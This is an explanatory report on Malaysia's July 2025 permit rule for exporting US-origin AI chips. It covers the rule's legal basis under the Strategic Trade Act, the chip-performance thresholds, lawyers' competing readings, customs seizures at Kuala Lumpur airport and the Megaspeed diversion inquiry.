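# Malaysia's July 2025 permit rule for exporting US-origin AI chips

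## Why did Malaysia start to control AI chips leaving the country?

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance artificial intelligence (AI) chips of US origin needs a Strategic Trade Permit, the ministry's permission to move a controlled good. The rule, announced in MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), took effect immediately. It is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires shippers to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that a good will be used for a forbidden purpose.

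The chips are processors, mostly Nvidia's, that are used in data centres and to train AI models. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Malaysia had no such policy, and MITI based its permit rule on a law that parliament had passed against weapons of mass destruction.

### What the Strategic Trade Act controls

In 2004 the UN Security Council called on member states to set up export controls against the spread of such weapons, and MITI's *FAQ* on the Act gives that resolution as the reason for it. Malaysia also needed to repair its reputation. Lieggi and Sabatini write in *Malaysia's Export Control Law* that the country had been caught up in numerous cases of weapons-related trafficking. The government announced the Act in April 2010, just before President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, so there was some precedent for Malaysia introducing an export control shortly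 before a date that mattered to the US government.

The Act controls goods in two ways. The first is the Strategic Items List, which covers goods and technology in eleven categories, including military items, electronics, computers and aerospace. Anything on the list needs a permit, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. To add a good, the minister must publish an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. The second is section 12, the catch-all control for goods that are not on the list. A shipper must give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item if the authorities have told the shipper that it may be used in a "restricted activity", or if the shipper knows or has reason to believe it may be. The authorities then decide whether the goods may leave, and can require a permit.

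Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that went before parliament, defines restricted activity narrowly, as any activity that helps to develop, make, handle, store or spread weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people engaged in such work. Before July 2025, the Act therefore did not restrict a Malaysian firm from sending a powerful but unlisted server to a Chinese internet company to run a shopping app, though the US government would have objected.

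Exporting means taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, loading them for that purpose, or sending technology abroad electronically. Bringing goods in transit means bringing them into Malaysia from another country when they are due to leave again, on the same conveyance or a different one, whether or not anyone unloads them. A foreign ship that merely passes through under international law does not count. Transhipment means taking goods off the conveyance that brought them and loading them onto another, or back onto the same one, to leave Malaysia under shipping papers such as a through bill of lading. The 2010 bill applied the catch-all's notice duty only to exports, but MITI's FAQ and its July 2025 announcement apply it to all three. Conventus Law (2017) also describes an amending bill under which goods count as exported once customs has cleared them to leave, or once they are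 aboard a ship or plane about to depart.

Two limits of the Act mattered in 2025. It does not control imports, according to MITI's FAQ, and its export controls do not apply to a server that stays in a Malaysian data centre, whoever rents it.

### Why Washington follows the chips abroad

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips out of concern that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" will pass commercial advances in chips and AI to its armed forces, and that the United States will lose its lead in both fields. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in 2022, and Nvidia then made modified chips for the Chinese market. In 2023 the department extended the controls to those chips, partly by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. The department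 has since loosened some controls. In August 2025 it approved Nvidia's H20 chip for sale in China, and JD Supra reported that in early 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain other exports.

A ban on direct sales does little if a buyer in a third country can pass the chips on. US law therefore also covers re-export, which *What is a reexport?*, from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines as shipping an item subject to US export rules from one foreign country to another. The bureau's regulations cover all items of US origin "wherever located", as well as foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or derive from certain American technology. A Malaysian reseller may thus need a licence from Washington to ship a server from Johor to Shenzhen, and shipping without one risks civil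 penalties and the loss of the right to receive American exports. But the officers who can inspect cargo in Malaysian ports work for Malaysia and enforce Malaysian law.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. The Trump administration said in May that it would scrap the limits. It then needed another way to deal with chips that reached China through third countries, and Malaysia was already suspected of being one of those countries.

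### From the Singapore servers to the permit rule

The suspicion had grown out of a fraud case in Singapore. On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police raided multiple premises, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said on 3 March that Dell and Supermicro had sold servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He could not say whether they had stayed there. He thought that they might contain Nvidia chips and that someone had lied about their final destination, and he had asked both the United States and Malaysia for information. He also said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off and that the United States had made no request. Ten days later prosecutors put the transactions at US$390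 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). In 2026 another defendant faced a charge of conspiring to mislead Dell about who would use the servers, StratNews Global reported.

MITI replied on 4 March that it was working out whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. Its statement, carried in Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*, called Malaysia's system for monitoring strategic goods robust. It also said that Malaysia is neutral on unilateral sanctions (those one country imposes without a multilateral agreement), but that companies should mind other countries' export controls for their own protection. MITI repeated this position in June. Later in March, Malaysia said that its investigation had found no evidence of such shipments. This is hard to reconcile with the Singaporean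 minister's account, in which the leg to Malaysia was the only part of the route beyond Singapore that he was sure of.

The minister in charge of MITI, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then told the Financial Times that the Americans were "asking us to make sure that we monitor every shipment" of Nvidia chips coming to Malaysia, in remarks reprinted in The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025). Washington feared that servers bound for a Malaysian data centre would "suddenly move to another ship". Fortune (2025) added that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation.

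In June attention shifted from chips that might leave Malaysia to chips that Chinese companies were using there. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It first worked through a Singaporean subsidiary and then, at the data centre's request, through a newly registered Malaysian company. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters, while the chips stayed in Malaysia. The reporters noted that it is hard to tell whether anyone broke US rules, because layers of intermediaries stand between the Chinese user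 and the American seller. They also reported that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion worth of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April alone, more than in all of 2024, which helps explain Washington's concern.

MITI responded on 18 June that it was checking whether the company had broken any local law, but that servers with Nvidia chips were "not classified as controlled items" under the Act, according to the statement in The Vibes' *Zero tolerance* (2025). It said data centres could make their own commercial decisions within the law, and Malaysia would help any government that wanted assistance in monitoring goods under that government's own export controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with it, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

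On 4 July, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, though the draft could still change (Bloomberg Law, *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns*, 2025). The draft was fairly soft, according to the fuller version of the report in Malay Mail (2025). Companies with headquarters in the United States or friendly countries could keep shipping without a licence for a few months, and exemptions would protect the chip-packaging plants on which the industry depends. Even so, a licence requirement threatened Malaysia's own supply, because its data-centre boom ran on imported Nvidia chips. MITI announced its permit rule on 14 July, ten days after the Bloomberg report.

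### MITI's reasons and the evidence of American pressure

MITI said in its announcement that the rule closes "regulatory gaps" while Malaysia reviews whether to put the chips on the Strategic Items List. The ministry had already conceded in June that the Act did not class the servers as controlled goods. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the latest amendment of the list to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the rule. Adding the chips to the list would have required another order in the Gazette, but under the catch-all the ministry needed only a directive from the Strategic Trade Controller, the official who runs the system.

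It is less clear by what standard the missing control was a gap. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives the purpose as controlling chips with potential military or mass-destruction uses, which is the language of the Act. The link between chips and weapons is real. In 2015 the United States blacklisted China's National University of Defense Technology for supporting supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities. But none of that spring's events involved a weapons programme. The Singapore case was about false declarations to suppliers, and the engineers with the suitcases were training a model for an AI developer. The gap is obvious when Malaysian law is compared with the American controls, since US law restricted onward shipments to China that Malaysian law would ordinarily have allowed.

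The ministry also said that it would not tolerate the misuse of Malaysia's jurisdiction for illicit trade. The day after the announcement, Tengku Zafrul told a press conference that MITI had found no smuggling. "So far, we have not found any," he said in The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025), adding that the investigation continued with the police, customs and the communications regulator. He attributed the "red flags" to Malaysia's growing importance in the industry. On this account, the rule was a precaution. His finding deserves some weight because several agencies were investigating. But before the rule, exporters did not ordinarily have to tell MITI about shipments of Nvidia servers, so the ministry had no permit applications to check for suspicious exports.

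MITI also told companies to comply with the international obligations that applied to them to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties that a country places on foreign companies for dealings it disapproves of. The minister repeated this on 15 July. For Nvidia chips, the relevant sanctions were American. The press gave a similar explanation for the rule. The Taipei Times (2025) wrote of "increasing pressure from Washington", and Agence France-Presse, in SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025), linked the rule to American worries about diversion to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie connected it to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get round US controls.

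The best evidence for pressure is the minister's own interview in March, because he described the request himself and had little to gain by inventing it. The design of the rule also suggests pressure. MITI's announcement covers only chips of US origin, which would be odd if weapons were the only concern. In its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which turns the announcement into instructions for shippers, MITI uses the two performance measures that Washington adopted in 2023 and asks permit applicants for a re-export licence from the country of origin. The rule came ten days after the Bloomberg report, but this is weaker evidence, since the task force had been at work since March and MITI may already have been preparing the rule. Public Investment Bank, a Malaysian bank whose note appears in Focus Malaysia's *MITI tightens controls amid US pressure over AI chip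 flow*, thought the rule might head off stricter American action, but that likely effect doesn't prove the motive.

According to the minister, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming Nvidia shipment. None of the evidence above shows that it specifically asked for a permit rule. The Act doesn't cover imports, so checking exports was the closest MITI could come to the request under existing law. An export check would have covered a server transferred to another ship, but not the engineers and their hard drives.

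Malaysia faced a 25 per cent US tariff on some of its exports from 1 August, and W.Media's *Malaysia imposes curbs on exports of US-origin AI chips* reported that some unnamed observers saw the rule as a concession in the tariff talks. The closest thing to confirmation is MITI's remark at the time that all matters of trade with the United States were "interlinked". The two governments signed a trade agreement with export-control commitments that October, but this is weak evidence of MITI's motives in July.

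## What does the rule require, and how did lawyers and industry receive it?

The Directive applies the catch-all's notice duty, which is triggered by knowledge or suspicion, to certain advanced AI chips. The notice goes to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the MITI office that runs the permit system. MITI's announcement of the same day opens with a much broader rule, under which every shipment of high-performance US-origin chips needs a permit. Whether the rule covers an ordinary sale to a Chinese internet company depends on which text one follows.

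### Which chips the Directive covers

MITI defines the chips by performance, under nine category codes. The main code, 3U090, covers integrated circuits of any make, including graphics processors, neural processors and custom-built chips. Baker McKenzie found that it mirrors 3A090, the category for such chips in the US regulations.

The code uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon, counting only silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. With a TPP limit alone, a buyer could build the same computing power out of a larger number of small chips, and the density limit makes that harder. A chip falls under 3U090 if it meets any one row of this table:

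| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3U090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3U090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3U090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3U090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The notice duty is the same for both tiers. Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt, but only if their TPP is below 4,800.

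To calculate TPP, the shipper multiplies the highest speed the maker advertises by the bit length of the operation, using whichever bit length gives the largest result. The speed must be for "dense" calculations. Many Nvidia data sheets list a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data. For the server version of the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second on that assumption, so the dense speed is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing that by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 19.4.

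The table below does the same for Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China, and its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The RTX 4090's figures come from Nvidia. The H20's speed comes from specifications reported in the trade press, and the calculation assumes that its die is the same size as the H100's.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Covered? |
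|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | Yes |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is too low for the rows that start at 1,600. Nvidia designed it to stay under the American limits, so it also stays under Malaysia's copy of them. In 2025 Nvidia needed Washington's approval to sell the H20 to China, but the Directive did not apply to a Malaysian trader exporting it. The Directive covers the RTX 4090, even though it is a gaming card, because its TPP is above 4,800. There is no minimum quantity, so the Directive applies even to a single card.

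Most of these chips travel inside servers. Code 4U090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain at least one qualifying chip. Codes 3A001.u, 4A003.u, 4A004.u and 4A005.u cover electronics and computers that match an entry on the Strategic Items List and reach the thresholds. Codes 5A002.u, 5A004.u and 5U992 do the same for encryption and other security products. This probably stops an exporter from arguing that a server with built-in encryption belongs in a different category.

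The directive is about unlisted goods but includes entries from the Strategic Items List, which is odd because anything on the list already needs a permit. Baker McKenzie therefore advised exporters to check their chips against the list as well.

### From classification to permit

Under MITI's industry guideline, the exporter first classifies the product using the maker's specifications and its Export Control Classification Number, the code that identifies a product under US export rules. If the product is below the thresholds, normal export procedures apply. If it meets them, or if the exporter can't tell, the exporter emails a completed AI Chip Assessment form to the Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment.

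On the form, the exporter gives the chip's model, maker, country of origin and quantity, and the shipment's route, carrier and dates. The exporter must also name the end user, describe the intended use, and declare whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. The Secretariat assesses the form and emails the exporter to say whether the shipment needs a permit. Neither the Directive nor the guideline sets a deadline for the reply, so the wait could be longer than 30 days.

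If the Secretariat requires a permit, the exporter applies for one and attaches a re-export licence from the country of origin and the maker's export-control classification. Malaysia's 2010 bill also required an end-use statement with every application. Yusof (2017), then the Strategic Trade Controller, explained in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* that firms handling other people's goods in transit or transhipment could submit papers such as invoices and bills of lading instead. After a permitted shipment, the exporter must file a delivery verification statement, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* (2025).

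The US re-export licence is the most important of these documents because it makes American approval a condition of Malaysian approval. A trader who needs a Malaysian permit to send H100s to China, for example, must get a US licence before getting the permit. The rules are less clear when US law requires no licence for the destination. The assessment form's checklist lists the American licence only "if applicable", but the Directive makes no such exception.

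The procedure also applies in Malaysia's free industrial and commercial zones. Companies with a MITI-approved internal compliance programme, which covers screening and record-keeping, may apply for one permit for several shipments. MITI decides these applications case by case. Before filing, companies are supposed to look for warning signs. MITI's examples include shell companies as buyers, large deals with newly established firms, and an unusually high number of chips for a data centre with no clear purpose. These are general signs of smuggling and are not specific to weapons.

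Failure to give notice under section 12(1) is an offence. MITI gives these maximum penalties for goods other than arms:

| | With intent or knowledge | Without intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both |
| Company | A fine of RM20 million | A fine of RM10 million |

The same figures were minimums in the 2010 bill. Yusof reported that the 2017 amendment turned the Act's minimum penalties into maximums and allowed offences to be settled by payment. Since June 2022, MITI has been able to offer this settlement to people who broke the Act unintentionally.

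### Does every shipment need a permit?

MITI's announcement contains both versions of the rule. Its first sentence requires a permit for every shipment, while the second describes section 12, which applies a suspicion test. Reporters mostly followed the first sentence. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025), for example, reported that anyone planning to handle such chips must notify the authorities 30 days ahead.

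Lawyers read the Directive differently. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, a shipper doesn't have to give notice unless it knows of or has grounds to suspect a weapons use. It added that MITI might still demand notice in every case. Baker McKenzie also thought that only a possible link to weapons would trigger the Directive. It left open how closely MITI would check exports for other purposes, such as sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications.

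Both firms also noticed that the Directive does not mention the United States. It covers any advanced chip that meets the thresholds, whatever its country of origin, so it is broader than the announcement in this respect. This makes little practical difference while American designs dominate the market, but a Malaysian exporter of powerful Chinese chips would have to follow the same procedure, including the requirement for a re-export licence from the country of origin.

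The strongest evidence for the lawyers' reading is that the Directive copies the suspicion test into its notice clause. Section 12 makes it an offence not to give notice when that test is met, and an official's directive can hardly extend an offence that parliament has defined. MITI also had a template in its December 2024 directive on ball bearings, which contains an almost identical clause. Nobody would expect every exporter of ball bearings to notify the ministry a month ahead.

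If the lawyers are right, the Directive added very little to the law, although MITI presented it as closing regulatory gaps. Section 12 already applied to any suspect unlisted item, whether or not a directive named it. Exporters would then mainly learn from the Directive which chips to be careful with and which documents to provide.

MITI's guideline also supports the broader reading. It calls for the assessment form whenever a chip meets the thresholds, and includes no question about suspicion at that step. In Rahmat Lim's version of the step, the shipment must also be one that might involve a restricted activity. MITI could defend its version on the ground that the Directive relies partly on the Controller's power to issue directives on export screening, which might justify a form for every qualifying chip. The Act also requires notice from anyone whom the authorities have told that an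 item may be used in a restricted activity, and MITI could argue that the authorities told everyone by issuing the Directive. But the Directive's notice clause lists only knowledge and suspicion, which weakens that argument.

Under the lawyers' reading, the rule still covers some sales that look civilian. "Restricted activity" includes transactions with people who work on weapons of mass destruction, so a shipper who knows that a Chinese university supports nuclear weapons research must give notice even if the servers are for its weather department.

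On balance, the narrow reading is the better interpretation of the law, but a careful exporter would still file the form, because emailing it takes little effort and failing to file could bring a fine of RM20 million.

Malaysia reported the rule to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members report their trade restrictions, on 17 July 2026. The WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as "non-automatic licensing" for the export of advanced AI chips, which means that exporters need approval and the government may refuse it. The entry does not include a condition about suspicion or name a country of origin. Malaysia justified the restriction by citing the exceptions in world trade law for security and for the protection of life and health, along with the UN resolution behind the Act.

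This wording is only weak evidence that all qualifying chip exports need a licence, because it looks like MITI's standard description of section 12 controls. The WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026) shows that Malaysia notified its control on bearings on the same day and in the same terms. The wording is better evidence on whether the rule covers only American chips, because Malaysia had a chance to tell other governments that it did and did not.

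### What the rule leaves out

Like the Act, the rule does not cover imports or chips that stay in Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) confirmed in November 2026 that Malaysia still required no licence to import AI chips. MITI therefore has no licence records of its own showing how many chips should be in the country, which makes it harder to notice when some leave.

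Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users, Teoh reported, although people in the industry estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia's contracts require its cloud partners to provide information about their customers and keep Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. In November 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, by then the minister in charge of MITI, was asked about a company suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips.

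The Directive does not cover the results of the computing either, because all nine of its codes are for hardware, not software or technology.

### How industry reacted in 2025

The first favourable reactions came from unnamed people in the industry, who told W.Media that the rule was a step in the right direction to placate Washington after the smuggling allegations. They talked more about Malaysia's reputation than about the paperwork. This makes sense for data-centre operators, who depended on imported Nvidia chips and had little reason to export them. The rule hardly affected them as long as the chips stayed where they were, but returning a faulty server to a foreign supplier counts as an export, and the Directive has no exception for repairs.

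Freight forwarders had more reason to worry, because the Directive addresses them by name even though they carry other people's goods and may know little about the buyer. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) shows that the Secretariat held an online session on "key operational issues" on 12 August, four weeks after the rule took effect. It then invited logistics and semiconductor companies to a one-day workshop in Kuala Lumpur on 2 October, run with the US State Department's export-control programme and limited to 40 seats. It warned in the invitation that the Directive "introduces a legal liability for Malaysian freight forwarders". MITI evidently expected these firms to have practical difficulties, but the invitations do not record what the firms thought.

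Companies were still struggling with chip rules in November 2026, when The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a need for more guidance, this time on stricter American licensing.

### The listing review and the plan to amend the Act

In July 2025 MITI was considering adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, which would have settled the argument about suspicion. In April 2026 MITI still showed no amendment to the list since the rule took effect, and in July 2026 Malaysia told the WTO that the chips were "unlisted".

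MITI's website has a copy of the Directive in a file marked 8 December 2025. The document itself is still dated 14 July 2025 and does not mention any changes. Its chip list differs slightly from the one in MITI's undated guideline. The guideline has a single entry under 4U090 for computers with chips from either tier, while the December file has a separate entry for each tier. If this was the update, it did not change which goods the Directive covers.

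MITI had begun a review of the whole Act before it made the chip rule. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes a consultation on 33 amendments and five new provisions, which closed in January 2025. One proposal would let MITI add goods to the Strategic Items List by notification, without an order in the Gazette, making it much easier to list the chips. Others would give port, marine and aviation officials enforcement powers under the Act and strengthen officers' powers to examine documents and digital data when they check whether goods are listed.

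MITI originally aimed to bring the changes into force on 1 January 2026. It had dropped that date by November 2025, when the Secretariat's presentation to exporters in Singapore, *Regulatory Updates* (2025), listed the amended Act as planned for 2026, with no day set. MITI's April 2026 list of strategic trade legislation included new regulations from 2025 but no amending Act.

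## How has the rule been enforced?

Malaysian customs announced two seizures of servers with advanced AI chips in 2026, one on 26 June and the other on 28 October. Both shipments were passing through the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. MITI and customs are also checking whether chips left the country through Megaspeed, a Singapore company with a Malaysian affiliate. They have not reported any finding against the company.

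### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* and The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) covered the June seizure, and AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) covered the October one. Customs gave these details:

| | June | October |
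|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.92 million, including duties and taxes | About RM49.5 million |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
| Status when announced | One suspect in detention, a Malaysian company called in, investigation under section 12 | A Malaysian company called in, investigation continuing |

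Customs said that in both cases the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. Zulkifli Muhammad, the airport's customs director in June, said the shipment papers listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions. This presumably works because a delivery to Malaysia attracts less scrutiny at the start of the route than a delivery to China would. American prosecutors alleged a similar scheme in August 2025, when they charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a company in El Monte, California, to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore.

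The servers seized in October were worth about RM1.65 million each, compared with RM735,000 for those seized in June. They may have been newer models or held more chips, but customs did not say. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that Aspalila Ag Tuah, the customs director who announced the October seizure, declined to give details of the chips' origin or final destination. Zulkifli also withheld further details in June. The press reports on the two seizures do not name the companies involved or the chips' maker or model.

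Customs has not disclosed the chip model, so nobody outside the investigation can check that the chips were powerful enough for the rule to cover them. It has reason to withhold details while it is still looking for suspects.

Aspalila said customs suspected that the network behind the June shipment also sent the October one. She linked at least five cases to this syndicate, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The two announced seizures come to about RM102 million, so either the other cases involved little or no seized cargo, or her total was a rough minimum. Customs has not published its evidence connecting the cases, so the idea that one syndicate was behind them remains the investigators' theory.

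Both directors said that sending the servers on would have required a permit. Zulkifli also reminded shippers to notify MITI at least 30 days before moving controlled AI chips, and the reports of his remarks do not mention suspicion as a condition. Customs therefore seems to follow the broad reading of the rule. A defendant could argue, using the lawyers' narrower reading, that the prosecution must prove knowledge or suspicion of a link to weapons. The false descriptions suggest that someone wanted to hide the servers, but they would not by themselves prove such knowledge or suspicion, because a smuggler who was only evading American export controls would have hidden them too.

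Seizure may deter smugglers more than the fine, because the maximum fine for a company, RM20 million, is well under half the value of the June shipment.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The airport cases involved goods that were only passing through Malaysia. Megaspeed's chips were imported for use in data centres, which Malaysian law allows without a permit. It is still unclear whether any of them later left the country.

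According to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026), Megaspeed International is a cloud computing company that was once a Chinese gaming firm named 7Road International. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents data centre space and brings in its own servers and chips. The group faces allegations that it may have helped deliver restricted chips to China.

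The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In their statement, the departments announced no charge against Megaspeed and referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

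Megaspeed kept receiving chips after Nvidia's ban. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia said that the US Commerce Department had allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. The trade records do not show that any of these chips left Malaysia.

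The case became a political problem for Malaysia in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. On 10 November, Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister in charge of MITI, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation. He explained there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", Teoh reported.

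Three days later MITI took a different line, saying it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by the companies had since left Malaysia and whether any such exports were legal. The ministry also denied ever clearing either company (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). MITI officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry's statement said these visits were regular monitoring and "should not be taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (quoted in Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). The ministry warned companies against misrepresenting their dealings with government agencies, which suggests that someone had been citing the visits as proof of innocence, though MITI did not say who.

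Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. His remark is weak evidence, because MITI was still checking.

On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed that since April 2025 the police had been investigating American allegations that people had illicitly bought AI chips and diverted them through Malaysia, according to the Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The police were examining whether the country served as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. They were working under the Strategic Trade Act, led by MITI and helped by customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. Saifuddin called the investigation "very complex". AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?*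 (2026) noted that he did not say whether the police had found evidence for the allegations.

Johari and Saifuddin may both have been right about the investigations. Johari was talking about Speedmatrix, while Saifuddin described an inquiry into diversion through Malaysia in general, and the reports do not quote him naming Speedmatrix as a suspect. The government's statements about foreign requests are harder to reconcile. Saifuddin said the United States had complained through MITI, but Johari and Anwar said Malaysia had received no formal request. The best explanation is probably that Washington complained about smuggling in general without formally asking for help with Megaspeed.

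The police inquiry also began before the permit rule. For shipments before July 2025, investigators could not use the Directive and would have to rely on the catch-all provision.

On 19 November the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law. The review would examine whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported, and whether the shipments had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review was broader than a check on one company and came after the United States had tightened its own controls on chip exports to Malaysia.

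Washington acted against the companies first. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to deal with them and will probably not get one, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the official reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Speedmatrix is on the list, but this does not establish that it sent anything out of Malaysia, because a risk of involvement is a much lower standard than proof of diversion.

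Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with US and local laws. In a statement on 12 November, its chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said the company had cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to check its compliance. The law firm would also lead a "comprehensive census" of Megaspeed's graphics processors, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The count could be useful evidence if investigators can compare it with import records, but Megaspeed is paying for it. Reporters have not quoted a separate reply from Speedmatrix. Singapore's police said their investigation was continuing.

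### Why it is hard to tell whether chips have left

MITI has no import licences to show how many chips a company should have. Inspectors who visit a data centre can see which servers are there that day, but they cannot tell whether others are missing unless they know how many to expect.

Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). "We don't even know who are importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

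Johari's complaint is surprising, because Bloomberg identified Megaspeed's imports from Malaysian trade records, so customs must have some information about who brings in chips. The complaint makes more sense if those records are incomplete or hard to search, for example because importers describe the same servers in different ways. In that case, Malaysia could learn a good deal by improving its own records, without waiting for Washington.

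An American list would still help, because MITI could compare it with customs declarations and with the servers it finds in data centres. But the list might also have gaps. Bloomberg found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, its figure was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025, Nvidia said its checks had found everything in place. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses and located the missing hardware there. If the manufacturer had this much trouble tracking one customer, MITI will not be able to locate the chips from a list of names alone.

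Malaysia may also have to wait for information from the United States. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the US in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

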